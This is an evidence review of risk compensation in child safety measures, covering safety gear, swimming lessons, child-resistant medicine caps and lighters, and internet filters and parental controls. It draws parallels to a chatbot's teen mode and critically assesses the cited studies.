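The child may get bolder while the parent relaxes. In *Risk compensation in children*, the study of intended risk-taking described earlier, Morrongiello, Lasenby and Walpole also asked children why they would take more risks in gear. Some thought, often reasonably, that gear protected them from serious injury. Others wrongly thought it made them invulnerable to any injury or better at the activity. Those mistaken beliefs come closer to lulling than anything in the interviews with mothers.

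For *Understanding children's injury-risk behavior* (2007), researchers filmed children aged 7 to 12 running an obstacle course with real hazards, once in safety gear and once without. The two runs went in opposite directions to limit the benefit of practice. The children went faster in gear and fell, tripped and bumped into things more often. Those who scored high on thrill-seeking changed the most.

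The same children ran both times, so the researchers avoided the selection problem that spoils most comparisons of adult cyclists with and without helmets. Other explanations are possible. Bulky gear may itself cause a few trips, although it is harder to see how the gear alone would make anyone faster. Children may also take the gear as a hint to run as hard as they can. The researchers counted stumbles on a short course and did not measure whether children in gear get hurt more often.

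In ordinary play the effect is less clear. *A pilot case crossover study of the use of padded headgear* followed 40 junior Australian footballers, averaging about twelve years old, over 15 matches. Players had about as many contacts to the head and body with soft padded headgear as without it. Boys had more body contacts when they wore it, but with so few players, a difference in one subgroup may well be due to chance. The Montreal interviews with injured children, in *Risk-compensation behavior in children*, also did not support risk compensation, even after the researchers allowed for personality and type of activity.

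### Swimming lessons

Swimming lessons are more like an AI product's teen mode than helmets are. Businesses sell the lessons partly as protection, few parents know how much protection they give, and an adult still has to watch the child.

Researchers in New Zealand surveyed 882 parents of children aged two to four. Of these, 555 had a child at a swim school, and the researchers found the other 327 through early childhood centres. The table shows how many parents in each group held each of four beliefs.

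| Belief | Swim-school parents | Other parents |
|---|---|---|
| Age two or younger is the best time to teach swimming | 42% | 29% |
| Lessons are the best way to prevent toddler drowning | 57% | 47% |
| Toddlers can learn to save themselves if they fall into water | 43% | 33% |
| Developing swimming ability is better than relying on adult supervision | 35% | 30% |

The last belief is the most worrying, but the gap there is small enough to be due to chance. The other gaps don't prove that swim schools mislead parents, because parents who already think toddlers can save themselves have more reason to pay for lessons. In both groups, around a third of parents put swimming ability ahead of supervision for children this young. *Caregiver water safety knowledge and views of toddler water competency* (Johnson and Lawson, 2023) reports similar views among American caregivers. Of 650 people looking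 after children aged one to four, 36% agreed that a toddler doesn't need to be watched as closely in a pool after lessons, and 47% disagreed.

Morrongiello, Sandomierski and colleagues (2013), in *Are parents just treading water*, questioned the same parents near the start and end of ten weekly swimming lessons for children aged two to five. One group of parents also received regular, detailed feedback on their child's swimming. Parents underestimated how much supervision their children needed by as much at the end as at the start, with or without feedback. On average, they thought a child could save itself from drowning by the age of 6.21. They became more accurate about how well their own children could swim, but remained fairly poor judges.

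Ten weeks of lessons therefore didn't make these parents any laxer than they already were. But a later study by Morrongiello, Sandomierski and Spence, who surveyed 387 parents on four occasions, suggests that lessons can make parents laxer. Parents who believed their child could stay safe in the water thought the child needed less supervision, according to a summary by Della Bona, Crawford and colleagues (2023) in *Using ERIC to Assess Implementation Science in Drowning Prevention Interventions*. *Building the Foundation of Aquatic Literacy in 4–6 Years-Old Children*, a review of teaching methods, similarly reports that the more progress parents saw, the less risk of drowning they perceived and the weaker their attitudes to supervision became.

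The two findings are compatible if parents respond to how well they think a child swims and pay little attention to how many lessons the child has had. But 69% of the parents in the later study dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusual.

Johnson, Boriack and colleagues (2021) found a similar link in *Predictors of swimming pool supervision for caregivers of toddlers*, an earlier analysis of the survey of 650 Americans. They scored how attentively respondents said they supervised, from 10 to 50, and asked which of six water skills the toddler had, such as floating for a minute. After adjusting for other factors, they found that supervision scores were 0.88 points lower for each skill the respondent credited to the toddler, or about five points lower for all six skills than for none.

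The raw averages were 34.5 for toddlers who had taken lessons and 38.4 for those who hadn't, but lessons made no significant difference after the same adjustment. Lessons could still weaken supervision. If they do, it is probably by making the child seem more competent, and an analysis that holds perceived competence constant removes that effect.

There are reasons to distrust the answers. Even after the researchers discarded 266 of the 916 questionnaires for signs of poor quality, caregivers reported that 32% of the one-year-olds in this survey could swim 25 metres without stopping, which is hard to believe. Some caregivers also contradicted themselves. While 84% said that they gave a toddler in the pool their full attention, 38% said that they could leave the toddler there for a minute to check their phone outside the pool.

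There are better measurements of how accurately parents judge their children's swimming. *Do parents know how far their child can swim* (2026) compared parents' estimates with instructors' tests of children from 12 schools in Victoria, Australia, over distances of up to 50 metres. Of 365 parents and carers, 58% judged their child's distance correctly. They were most accurate about children who could swim the full 50 metres or couldn't swim at all. The researchers suspect that misjudgments make some parents complacent, but they did not measure supervision.

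Parents can overestimate the safety of things that protect children much less than swimming lessons do. In a poll by Australia's Royal Children's Hospital, 29% of parents wrongly believed that a lilo or inflated pool toy would prevent a child from drowning.

### Lessons and drowning deaths

By the late 2000s, some health professionals worried that swimming lessons for very young children might increase drownings by making parents less vigilant. Ruth Brenner and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health tested this by comparing children who had drowned with living children of the same age and sex from the same area. NIH's *Swimming Lessons Do Not Increase Drowning Risk in Young Children* (2009) reports that, among children aged one to four, 2 of the 61 who drowned had taken lessons, compared with 35 of the 134 living children. After adjustment, formal lessons were associated with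 an 88% lower risk of drowning, with plausible values ranging from 3% to 99%. Lessons also seemed to protect children aged 5 to 19, but that difference was not statistically significant.

NIH presented the result as easing the concern about vigilance. It suggests that parents did not relax enough after lessons to cancel the benefit, but they may have relaxed enough to reduce it. The estimate also depends heavily on two children who drowned, and families who pay for lessons may already be more careful around water.

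Later evidence has not settled the matter. Criel, Severijns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 33 studies in *Basic swimming or water safety skills training for drowning prevention in children* and concluded that swimming lessons may reduce drowning deaths. They rated most of the evidence as low or very low certainty and warned that differences in supervision could distort comparisons of drowning rates.

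They had more confidence in a study of SwimSafe, a programme in rural Bangladesh that teaches swimming, water safety and rescue. The study compared about 58,000 children in the programme with 103,000 others and found fewer drownings among the participants. Criel and colleagues note that adults in poor areas are not always available to watch children. This may help explain the programme's success, since the lessons could not much reduce supervision that was already limited.

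Being able to swim does not make a child safe. Among the drowning victims aged 5 to 19 in Brenner's study, 48% could swim at least 50 feet. *A qualitative examination of causal factors and parent/caregiver experiences* reports that, according to parents in Australia, half of the children in non-fatal drownings had taken lessons or were familiar with water. Many children who never get into trouble have also taken lessons, including more than half of Brenner's comparison group aged 5 to 19, so these figures do not show that lessons fail.

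### Telling parents about close calls

Doctors recommend swimming lessons while trying to keep parents watchful. *Swim Lessons*, the American Academy of Pediatrics' advice to families, warns that lessons don't make children "drown proof" and calls for constant, close supervision. Parents can easily agree with a general warning like this and then forget it.

In a 2013 study by Morrongiello and her colleagues, parents who had experienced a close call were more aware of the risk of drowning and favoured watching more closely and from nearer by. The researchers therefore suggested telling other parents close-call stories during a course of lessons, along with detailed reports of what their child can and can't do. They didn't test the stories on parents, and a story may have less effect than seeing one's own child go under. The nearest test in Criel and colleagues' review is a randomised trait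 in which 280 children, about ten years old, watched either videos of people describing drowning experiences or videos about preventing dog bites. A week later, those who had seen the drowning videos did better on measures of knowledge and safe behaviour. This was one of the few results the reviewers rated as high in certainty.

Studies of programmes for parents have mostly measured attitudes. Love-Smith, Koon and colleagues (2022) gave parents a brief water-safety session during their children's swimming lessons, and attitudes to staying within arm's reach improved. The study had no comparison group, and parents who have just attended a safety session know which answers are expected. Johnson and colleagues describe a Canadian programme, S.A.F.E.R. Near Water, whose seminars and posters also changed what parents knew and believed.

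They also cite an Australian pilot at public pools that went further and observed how parents behaved. The pilot used signs, information cards and lifeguards trained to talk to parents about supervision, and supervision then improved. Those reminders reached parents at the poolside, while they were supposed to be watching their children. A chatbot company would have to reach parents who switched on a teen mode months ago and no longer open the controls.

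## Child-resistant medicine caps and cigarette lighters

In 1972 the US Food and Drug Administration began to require child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other medicines, to stop young children from poisoning themselves. The rule meant that the caps also reached families who would never have chosen them. Viscusi compared poisonings before and after the rule in two papers, published in 1984 and 1985, and concluded that the caps had not made children safer and might have done harm.

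Aspirin poisonings among young children followed much the same trend after the child-resistant cap rule as before it. Poisonings from analgesics (painkillers) rose from 1.1 per 1,000 under-fives in 1971 to 1.5 in 1980. After Viscusi accounted for growing sales, 47% of the rise was still unexplained. He estimated that the rule led to 3,500 additional analgesic poisonings a year, according to *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous*, a Wichita Liberty blog post that reprints the conclusion of his 1984 paper.

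Viscusi thought spillover explained the rise. Parents tend to take precautions for the whole medicine cabinet at once, so a mother who stops locking it because the aspirin now has a safety cap also exposes her child to the painkillers that don't have one. He found a similar pattern for prescription drugs and cleaning and polishing agents. He thought an effect this large was unlikely if parents were behaving fully rationally, and inferred that the caps had lulled them.

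That inference is weak because the poisoning records don't show what parents believed. An unexplained rise that began in 1972 could have many causes, and Viscusi conceded in the 1985 paper that he could not separate the effect of the caps from other changes in behaviour during the 1970s. He also counted parents who left the caps off as part of the lulling effect. Some of them may have trusted the caps too much, but a grandmother with arthritis may leave a bottle open because she struggles with the cap.

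Safety caps were also on sale long before 1972, which further weakens the comparison. According to Duke University Libraries, the paediatrician Jay Arena led a campaign for them, and St. Joseph's aspirin, in advertisements from 1958, was the first medicine sold with one. If many families already had capped aspirin, the 1972 rule changed less, and both its benefits and any lulling effect would be harder to detect.

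Opponents of regulation quickly began citing the result. Hood (1990), in *Let the Market Protect Consumer Safety*, called the rule a "debacle" and used it to argue that government should not be responsible for product safety. Wichita Liberty turned the 3,500 extra poisonings into 3,500 extra deaths. That figure is impossible, because all the medicines and household chemicals in question killed 216 children under five in 1972 and far fewer in every later year, according to Qin (2020), *Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities From 1972 Through 2018*.

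### Deaths after the caps

Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which took over the packaging rules, studied deaths instead of poisonings. His first study, in 1996, covered oral prescription drugs. Packaging World's *CR packaging matters* reports that child-resistant packaging prevented an estimated 460 deaths among children under five between 1974 and 1992, a 45% reduction from the number he projected without it. In 2002 he estimated that the caps had cut child deaths from aspirin by 34%, or about 90 deaths.

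The aspirin estimate is much smaller than the raw fall in deaths. In 1981, CPSC's *National Poison Prevention Week Reminds Consumers To Protect Young Children From Poisons* reported that deaths had fallen 72% since 1972. Some of that reduction would have happened without caps, because families were buying less aspirin for their children or because childhood was becoming safer generally.

An earlier official estimate had tried to allow for this. CPSC (1993) announced that caps on aspirin and prescription medicine might have saved about 700 children. CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* explains that staff had adjusted for the general decline in accidental deaths among children and for changes in how much of each medicine people used. Rodgers's two totals add up to about 550. He worked for CPSC, which was defending the rule, so it is somewhat reassuring that his published figures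 were lower than those in its press releases.

Total poisoning deaths among children under five also fell faster after the rule. The CDC's 1985 bulletin *Childhood Poisonings* gives 456 deaths in 1959, and Qin gives 216 in 1972 and 55 in 1981. Deaths therefore fell by about 6% a year before the rule and 14% a year after it.

The caps probably weren't the only cause of the change in pace. Deaths dropped from 216 to 149 in the first year, when people still had old bottles in their cupboards and the rule for prescription drugs had not yet taken effect. Qin also warns that nobody can say what share of the deaths in these totals the caps could have prevented. The categories for recent years may include food poisoning and illegal drugs.

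### How both results could be right

Viscusi and Rodgers measured different things. A cap mostly slows a child down, according to a recent review, *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, and the delay gives an adult time to step in. A toddler who has eaten two aspirins when her mother walks in and one who has eaten twenty both count as poisonings, but the first is much less likely to die. If the caps reduced large doses more than small ones, deaths could fall while the number of poisonings hardly changed.

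They also studied different periods. Viscusi's figures for analgesics stop in 1980, while Rodgers followed prescription drugs until 1992. Families needed time to use up old bottles, and some pharmacists were slow to comply. A 1984 investigation in New York found that nearly a third of pharmacies still did not dispense prescription drugs in child-resistant containers. Any benefit from the caps would therefore have appeared gradually, making it easy to mistake for the continuation of an earlier trend.

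The assumed trend matters a lot. CDC reports that emergency-room visits for products covered by the packaging rules fell from 5.7 per 1,000 children under five in 1973 to 3.4 in 1978, while visits for other products rose only from 1.8 to 1.9. It also cites an estimate that the rules prevented 86,000 poisonings between 1974 and 1981. On these figures, the caps seem to have worked well, with very little spillover to products not covered by the rules.

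But suppose that poisonings of both kinds would have fallen 6% a year anyway, as deaths had before 1972. The combined rate would then have dropped from 7.5 to about 5.6 by 1978 without any caps. The actual rate was 5.3, so the caps would account for only a small part of the drop. Doctors were getting better at saving poisoned children, so poisonings were probably falling more slowly than deaths, and the caps probably had a larger effect than this estimate implies. Still, two careful researchers could reach opposite conclusions from the same records by choosing different trends.

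Rodgers's studies can't rule out spillover, because he counted only deaths from the medicines that had caps and would have missed any harm from parents becoming careless with bleach or uncapped painkillers. The sizes of the two effects can still be compared. About 110,000 children under five went to emergency rooms for poisoning in 1983, and 55 died, or one for every 2,000 visits. If Viscusi's 3,500 extra poisonings were typical of these, they would cause about two deaths a year. Rodgers's estimate for prescription drugs alone comes to about 24 lives saved a year.

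So the caps probably saved lives on balance, even if Viscusi was right about spillover. It is less clear whether they reduced total poisonings, or how much parents relaxed. To settle that, someone would have had to visit homes in 1971 and again a few years later to record where families kept their medicines.

A newer rule, on liquid nicotine packaging, has produced a sharper change. Nationwide Children's Hospital's *New Study Finds Sharp Increase in Nicotine Pouch Ingestions Among Young Children* (2025) reports that the rate at which young children swallowed liquid nicotine rose by 450% between 2010 and 2015, then fell by 45% by 2023. Gary Smith, the study's senior author, links the decline to state laws and a 2015 federal law that required child-resistant packaging. Parents clearly didn't relax enough to prevent the decline, although part of it could be because families kept less liquid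 nicotine at home. The 2023 rate was still about three times the 2010 rate.

### How children get past the caps

Studies of individual poisonings show how caps fail at home. In 1986 nine American poison centres questioned the families of 2,015 young children who had swallowed prescription drugs. CDC's *Unintentional Ingestions of Prescription Drugs in Children Under Five Years Old* reports that somebody had not closed the cap properly in 18% of cases, and that the medicine was not in its original container in 25%.

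The families also sent in 382 containers. Of the 306 that were child-resistant, 200 (65%) no longer worked when tested. Sticky residue on the threads had ruined many of the caps on liquid medicines, and others had worn out. These containers came from homes where a child had got into the medicine, so the failure rate for all caps must have been lower. Still, worn-out caps could explain some of the poisonings that Viscusi blamed on careless parents.

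People often defeat child-resistant caps for convenience. In *Circumstances Involved in Unsupervised Solid Dose Medication Exposures Among Young Children*, Agarwal, Lovegrove and colleagues surveyed 4,496 people who called five poison centres in 2017 because a young child had got hold of pills. In about half of the cases involving prescription drugs, someone had already taken the pills out of their original packaging. Pills moved to another container were usually in a weekly pill organiser or a plastic bag.

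They most often said they had done this to remember to take the pills or to travel with them more easily. Most loose pills had been dropped or left out by accident, or someone was about to take them. These are ordinary difficulties of taking medicine every day. Grandparents, whose pills were involved in 31% of the prescription cases, may not have been thinking about children at all. People rarely volunteer that they trusted a cap too much, so the answers don't rule out lulling, but they suggest that most of these cases can be explained without it.

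A cap that keeps more children out may also annoy more adults into leaving it open. Richmond, Schwebel and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing closure compliance and ease of use for consumer product packs*, studied this trade-off with two tubs of laundry capsules that families used at home. One tub clicked when fully shut. Most of the researchers worked for Procter & Gamble, which makes such capsules and has an interest in packs that people will close.

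A parent who turns off a chatbot's teen mode because it keeps refusing homework questions would be acting much like people who move pills from child-resistant bottles into pill organisers. How well the mode works in practice depends on how many families keep it on, which a laboratory test would not measure.

### Lighters in 200 homes

Cigarette lighters provide a closer test, because researchers measured both children's ability to defeat the safeguard and parents' reaction to it. BIC was developing a child-resistant lighter and worried that it might backfire, as the caps seemed to have done. In 1990 it commissioned a field study, which Viscusi and Cavallo later published. Researchers gave test lighters to 200 households with young children in New York, Chicago and Memphis, and questioned the parents before and after.

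After a demonstration, 38% of the children tested could work an ordinary lighter, but only 5% could work the child-resistant one, a reduction of 87%.

The danger the parents saw in lighters fell by 38%, and their concern about safety fell by 37%. More than 80% agreed that child-resistant lighters would give parents more peace of mind and make it less necessary to talk to children about lighter safety, and 48% thought parents would be less careful about where they left the lighters. The last question was about parents in general, and people may expect more carelessness from others than from themselves.

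Whether this relaxation makes children less safe depends on how much more often they can reach a lighter. In a simple version of the break-even model, the risk is proportional to how often a child can reach a lighter, multiplied by the chance that the child can work it. That chance fell from 38% to 5%, so access would have to rise about 7.6-fold to cancel the gain. If a child could already reach a lighter more than about 13% of the time, even leaving one within reach all day wouldn't increase access that much.

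The 7.6 figure is imprecise. If the researchers tested one child per household, 5% is about ten children, and the true share could plausibly be as high as 9%. Access would then need to rise only about fourfold. Children who live with a lighter for months also get far more practice than children got in the test. Even so, few parents become four times as careless because a lighter is somewhat safer.

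Viscusi and Cavallo forecast that the new lighters would reduce injuries by 50 to 85%, after allowing for parents taking less care. On the simple model, an 85% reduction would mean that access rose by only about 14%, while a 50% reduction would mean that it almost quadrupled. The low end of the forecast therefore allowed for parents becoming much more careless.

These parents may not have been lulled in the strict sense. If anything, they underrated the mechanism, since they thought the danger had fallen by 38% while their children's ability to light the lighter had fallen by 87%. But their ratings of danger weren't probabilities, and some parents may have been thinking of burns to adults, which the mechanism would hardly affect. Viscusi and Cavallo concluded in 1994 that the mechanism's protection would far outweigh the reduction in parents' care. Viscusi has since said the same parents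 were lulled into a false sense of security, which is a stronger claim than the study's measurements support.

BIC wanted to sell the lighter, so it had an interest in a favourable answer. But the study reported plenty of unflattering evidence about parents, and it made a forecast that later injury records could contradict.

### Injuries after the lighter standard

The American standard for child-resistant lighters took effect in July 1994. When the CPSC announced it, the agency said that young children playing with lighters caused about 150 deaths a year and that the standard should prevent about 100 of them. Its staff expected losses to fall by 70%, because they assumed that 50% of young children could work an ordinary lighter and at most 15% could work a new one. They did not allow for parents becoming less careful.

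Viscusi later helped check the forecasts against records of lighter injuries treated in American emergency rooms from 1990 to 2019. The table shows the average injury rate before the standard and how far it fell on average in the years after.

| Age group | Injuries per 100,000 people a year before | Fall afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 5.3 | 78% |
| 5 to 17 | 2.6 | 50% |
| Adults | 1.1 | 37% |

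Some of the 78% fall had nothing to do with the mechanism, because Americans were giving up smoking and fewer homes had lighters. The analysis corrected for this with a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the fall among adults from the fall among young children. Adults shared the decline in smoking but had little to gain from a mechanism that stops toddlers. The rate for under-fives fell by about 4.1 injuries per 100,000 and the adult rate by about 0.4. The difference of about 3.7 is some 70% of the original rate of 5.3, and the full analysis put it at 71%.

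This result is well within the range that Viscusi and Cavallo had forecast and almost exactly what CPSC expected, but it depends somewhat on the method. It assumes that without the standard, young children's injuries would have fallen by the same number per 100,000 as adults' injuries. If they would instead have fallen by the same percentage, the reduction due to the standard is about 65%.

A more serious doubt is whether injury rates among under-fives and adults were following the same trend before the standard. Between 1990 and 1993 the rate more than tripled among under-fives but rose by only 38% among adults. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but four years of data can hardly show whether the trends matched. If the rise among under-fives was a temporary spike, some of the later fall would have happened without the standard. If the rise would otherwise have continued, the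 standard reduced injuries by even more than the analysis found.

Fire records support the result. *Study of the effectiveness of the US safety standard* (Smith, Greene and Singh, 2002) used fire department reports of fires that children had started while playing with cigarette lighters. Under-fives started 80 of the 113 fires reported in 1985–87, before the standard, and 144 of the 298 reported in 1997–99. Because the totals depended on how many departments took part, the study compared the number of fires started by under-fives with the number started by older children. After adjustment for population, the ratio had fallen by 58% (plausible range 38 to 77%).

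Hospital records show almost the same result on this comparison. The injury rate fell to 22% of its earlier level among under-fives and to 50% among older children, a fall of 56% for under-fives relative to older children. The comparison probably understates the benefit, because the mechanism seems to have protected some older children too. Injuries among those aged 5 to 17 fell by 38% relative to the adult trend.

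Smith and two colleagues estimated that the standard prevented 3,300 fires and 100 deaths in 1998. All three worked for CPSC, which had written the standard, but the hospital analysis produced similar results, and the two methods would have to err in similar ways for both to be wrong.

The injury records show that any offset from less careful parents was partial, but not how large it was. Injuries fell by 71%, while children's ability to work the test lighter fell by 87%. Attributing the whole difference to careless parents would give an offset of about 18%. But the lighters in shops only had to pass the official test, and a lighter that barely passed would be expected to cut injuries by about 70% even if parents' behaviour did not change.

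Some adults also disabled the child-resistant mechanism. Smith and colleagues examined 59 child-resistant lighters that under-fives had used to start fires, and found that someone had disabled the mechanism on 13 of them. Like the broken medicine caps, these lighters are not a fair sample, because all of them had started fires.

Parents may have become less careful with the long-necked "multipurpose" lighters used for barbecues and fireplaces, which the 1994 standard left out because they had not seemed dangerous to children. By 1998, young children were starting an estimated 800 fires a year with them, causing 20 deaths. The growing popularity of these lighters might also be part of the reason. Even if less careful parenting caused all 800 fires, they would offset only about a quarter of the 3,300 that the standard prevented. A separate standard has covered multipurpose lighters since December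 2000. Deaths and injuries from children playing with matches fell during the same years, which also counts against a general decline in care.

Lighters may have done better than medicine caps partly because adults don't have to remember to secure them after use, while a medicine cap works only if someone closes it properly. A typical lighter has a metal shield that the user must press down before turning the wheel, and the mechanism re-engages as soon as the user lets go. A disposable lighter also lasts only two or three months, so worn mechanisms don't stay in use for long and new designs reach most homes quickly.

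### "Child-resistant" and "childproof"

The standard requires manufacturers to test their lighters on children, and regulators could demand similar evidence for AI safety claims. A panel of 100 children between 42 and 51 months old is given lighters without fuel that produce a sound or a light when a child operates them. The children have five minutes to try. Those who fail see two demonstrations and get another five minutes.

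The lighter passes if no more than 10 of the 100 children work it, and fails if more than 18 do. If between 11 and 18 do, the manufacturer tests a second panel, and the lighter passes if no more than 30 of the 200 children have worked it. A lighter can therefore pass even if up to 15% of the children tested can work it.

*16 C.F.R. Subpart A—Requirements for Child Resistance* aims for lighters that children under five cannot easily operate, but its test includes no child over 51 months, although older children are stronger and more skilful. The children also get only ten minutes with the lighter, which is very little practice. Smith and colleagues warn that some children can learn to work the lighters given enough time, and that children as young as two have operated lighters.

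A product that passes can fairly be called "child-resistant" but not "childproof", which implies that no child can work it. "Childproof" was nevertheless common from the start. In 1993, when the lighter standard was on its way, the New York Times ran an Associated Press report under the headline "Lighters Required to Be Child-Proof". In January 2022 BIC's Amazon shop was still advertising "Child Proof-Safety" lighters, although BIC had known since 1990 that about one child in twenty could work its test lighter. Duke University Libraries also calls the aspirin caps "childproof" in its account of Arena's campaign.

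A parent who takes the word "childproof" literally may see no reason to keep a lighter out of reach. Viscusi thought the same word had made parents careless about medicine. The evidence for this is indirect, since the poisoning and injury records don't separate families who believed the word from those who didn't. Researchers could test the word's effect directly by calling the same lighter "childproof" in some homes and "child-resistant" in others, then checking where parents kept it.

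If the term "child-resistant" does make parents careless, the lighter results suggest that a very effective mechanism can offset the harm. Medicine caps are less able to do this, because adults leave them open and move the pills elsewhere. Rodgers estimated that the caps were beneficial but warned that they were not childproof and said that safe storage mattered most. Safe Kids Worldwide (2020) gives parents the same advice.

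A parent who hears only that children can defeat a lighter's child-resistant mechanism may decide it is a nuisance and remove it. Smith and colleagues therefore recommended telling parents both that the mechanism prevents many fires and that some young children and most older ones can still get a flame.

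## Internet filters, parental controls and content labels

Child-resistant lighters stop so many children that parents could become much less careful and the lighters would still do more good than harm. Internet filters, which block certain websites or kinds of content on a home connection or a child's device, seem to stop much less, so a smaller drop in parents' care could make them harmful overall. Filters are also the older safeguard most like a chatbot's teen mode, because in both cases a company supplies the protection, a parent switches it on once, and the child then uses the product mostly out of the parent's sight.

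### How much home filters block

In *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), Przybylski and Nash of the Oxford Internet Institute tested whether filters keep sexual material away from adolescents. They started with a 2010 survey of 13,176 pairs of parents and children across Europe and Turkey. Parents said whether they filtered websites. The children, aged 11 to 16, filled in a confidential questionnaire about sexual images they had seen online in the past year and sealed it in an envelope.

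| Material the child had seen | Homes without a filter | Homes with a filter | Homes that must filter to protect one child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 17% | 12% | 17 |
| "Private parts" | 12% | 8% | 26 |
| People having sex | 13% | 9% | 24 |
| Violent sex | 4% | 2% | 77 |
| Any of these | 23% | 16% | 15 |

The last column uses a measure from medicine, the number of patients a doctor must treat for one to benefit. It is one divided by the difference in risk. Przybylski and Nash wanted a figure below ten and called the effect too small to matter in practice. That seems harsh, because ten is a standard for medical treatments, and a filter is less trouble than most of those. A fall from 23% to 16% is also a reduction of more than a quarter.

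A bigger problem is that filters may not have caused the whole difference. Parents used filters for 29% of 11-year-olds but only 15% of 16-year-olds, while the share of children who had seen sexual material rose from 7.5% at age 11 to 35% at age 16. If the survey had equal numbers of each age and filters did nothing, those figures would still produce a gap of about three percentage points, almost half the gap in the table. Subtracting it leaves about 28 filtered homes for each child protected, instead of 15.

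Przybylski and Nash then registered an analysis plan and surveyed 1,004 British adolescents aged 14 and 15 and their caregivers. About 39% of the adolescents had seen sexual material in the past six months, whether or not their parents said they used a filter. In homes with filters, 14% had seen violent pornography, compared with 7% in homes without them.

Some parents probably installed a filter after finding out that their child had been watching violent pornography. That is more likely than filters leading teenagers to it. *Balancing risk and reward* (Burton, Lister and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Australia's online safety regulator, asked parents what had first prompted their rules or controls. For 18%, it was something bad that their child had seen or experienced online. When parents install a filter for this reason, it can look useless, or even harmful, when it is doing some good.

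Przybylski and Nash called the British result conclusive evidence that filters don't work, which is too strong. With fewer than 500 adolescents in each group, the true difference could plausibly be as much as six percentage points in either direction. The benefit in the European survey was about three or four points after adjustment for age, and a benefit of that size would fit the British result too. British providers had also begun to filter new connections by default, so some parents who said they had no filter may have had one without knowing it.

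Przybylski and Nash, in *Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents* (2017), used interviews with 515 British adolescents aged 12 to 15 and their caregivers. Of the caregivers, 115 said they used a home filter, 277 said they didn't and 123 didn't know. The adolescents were asked about seven unpleasant experiences, none of which was significantly less common in homes with a filter. Feeling pressure to share photos or information was more common in those homes.

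For each experience, Przybylski and Nash also calculated how much better the data fitted the hypothesis that filters do nothing than the hypothesis that they help. The ratios ranged from 1.44, which is almost no evidence, to 12.29, which is strong evidence. But the seven experiences included impersonation, stolen passwords and being cheated out of money, which nobody would expect a website filter to prevent. Only 2% of the adolescents, or about ten people, had seen something sexual that made them uncomfortable, which is too few to show much about filters.

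Home filters probably help a little with sexual material. In the break-even model, their efficacy is likely well under a third, so a father who used to catch 60% of dangerous episodes would cancel this benefit if he became even modestly less vigilant.

The figures may already include the effect of parents supervising less, but neither study measured supervision. Przybylski and Nash mention that filters may reassure parents, but say their results could undermine even that benefit.

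Narrower controls can work better. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), a review of ways to keep children away from adult services, considers controls built into a phone effective at blocking restricted apps if parents set them up correctly. It describes the supervision tools inside social media apps as less promising. In an internal Meta project called Myst, which surveyed 1,000 teenagers and their parents, time limits and access restrictions had little measurable effect on compulsive use. Blocking one app is a well-defined task, and much easier than keeping a child from seeing any sexual images on the internet or from using an app too much. Parents may not notice that the same settings menu offers both the easier and the harder kinds of protection.

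### Whether parents with controls supervise less

Burton and colleagues surveyed 3,454 Australian parent-child pairs, with children aged 10 to 17, between December 2024 and February 2025. Of the parents, 69% used at least one control. Among those who did, 85% said the controls were useful and met their needs, and 29% said their child had got round them, so at least 14% said both. The 29% counts only cases the parents knew about.

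A survey by the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI, 2026) found similar confidence among some 4,000 American and Australian parents and children. Depending on the control, 81 to 86% of parents and children said that it worked. Yet only 27% of the parents thought technology companies were effective at protecting children from harmful content. Parents can evidently trust parental controls even when they distrust the companies that provide them. FOSI's members include Apple, Google and TikTok, and Disney and TikTok helped pay for the survey, but these companies are unlikely to have wanted a result showing such a low opinion of technology companies.

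If this confidence lulls parents, we would expect those with controls to talk to their children and check on them less than they otherwise would. Surveys show that parents who use controls also tend to do more checking and talking. *How and Why Parents Guide the Media Use of Young Children* asked parents how often they used 17 kinds of guidance. Talking about safety, monitoring, and using controls or filters formed a single cluster in the first analysis. Burton and colleagues found that parents who were confident with technology were more likely than other parents to use controls (71% against 65%) and to monitor their child's activity (70% against 64%).

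The child's age alone can produce much of this pattern, so it does not rule out that controls make parents relax. The Australian survey gives the share of parents who did each thing, counting monitoring and talking only if they happened at least once a month.

| | Child aged 10–12 | 13–15 | 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a parental control | 85% | 70% | 40% |
| Monitor activity, such as messages or search history | 78% | 69% | 49% |
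| Talk with the child or give advice about being online | 88% | 85% | 75% |

If parents with and without controls were equally likely to monitor children of the same age, about 71% of parents with controls would still monitor across the whole sample, against 62% of the others, because parents of younger children are more likely both to use controls and to monitor. If controls instead made parents five percentage points less likely to monitor at every age, parents with controls would still monitor more, by about 69% to 64%. A researcher who compared the two groups without accounting for age would therefore miss the reduction in monitoring.

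Worry has the same effect as age. Among the Australian parents who had rules or controls, 41% had first introduced them after reading, hearing or seeing something about online safety. A quarter of parents who had recently discussed a sensitive subject, such as grooming or nude images, said that something they had read or seen prompted the conversation. An alarming news story can therefore lead a parent both to set up controls and to talk to their child. *Do parental control tools fulfil family expectations for child protection?*, a review that coded 40 studies, also lists parents' involvement and their wish to reduce risk among the factors that determine whether they use controls. Comparing parents who use controls with parents who don't therefore raises the same selection problem as in the helmet studies.

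Changes over time are more suggestive. EU Kids Online (2026), a research network, surveyed 28,465 children aged 10 to 16 in 19 European countries between April 2025 and April 2026. Half said their parents talked to them about what they did online, down from 66% in 2020, while parents were relying more on technical controls. Over the same period, the share of children who had been bothered or upset by something online in the past month rose from 7% to 23%. Sonia Livingstone, one of the researchers, described parents as relying on controls "instead" of talking to their children.

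This is what we would expect if controls were replacing conversation, and it is the best evidence for lulling among the parent surveys. But the network surveyed different children in the two periods, so the parents who stopped talking may not be the ones who installed controls. Parents may also have been talking less for another reason and turned to controls to compensate. Children probably got more upset because they saw worse things or spent more time online, so it would be rash to blame parents for much of the rise.

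The results of such surveys also depend heavily on who answers. In spring 2026, interviewers for the European Commission questioned 26,297 teenagers and 12,750 parents across the EU. According to a summary by the Lisbon Council, a think tank, 33% of parents said they relied on screen-time tools or parental controls, but only 19% of adolescents did. Parents may exaggerate, forget that a control has lapsed, or use one that the child hasn't noticed. Any of these would make it harder to compare homes with controls to homes without them.

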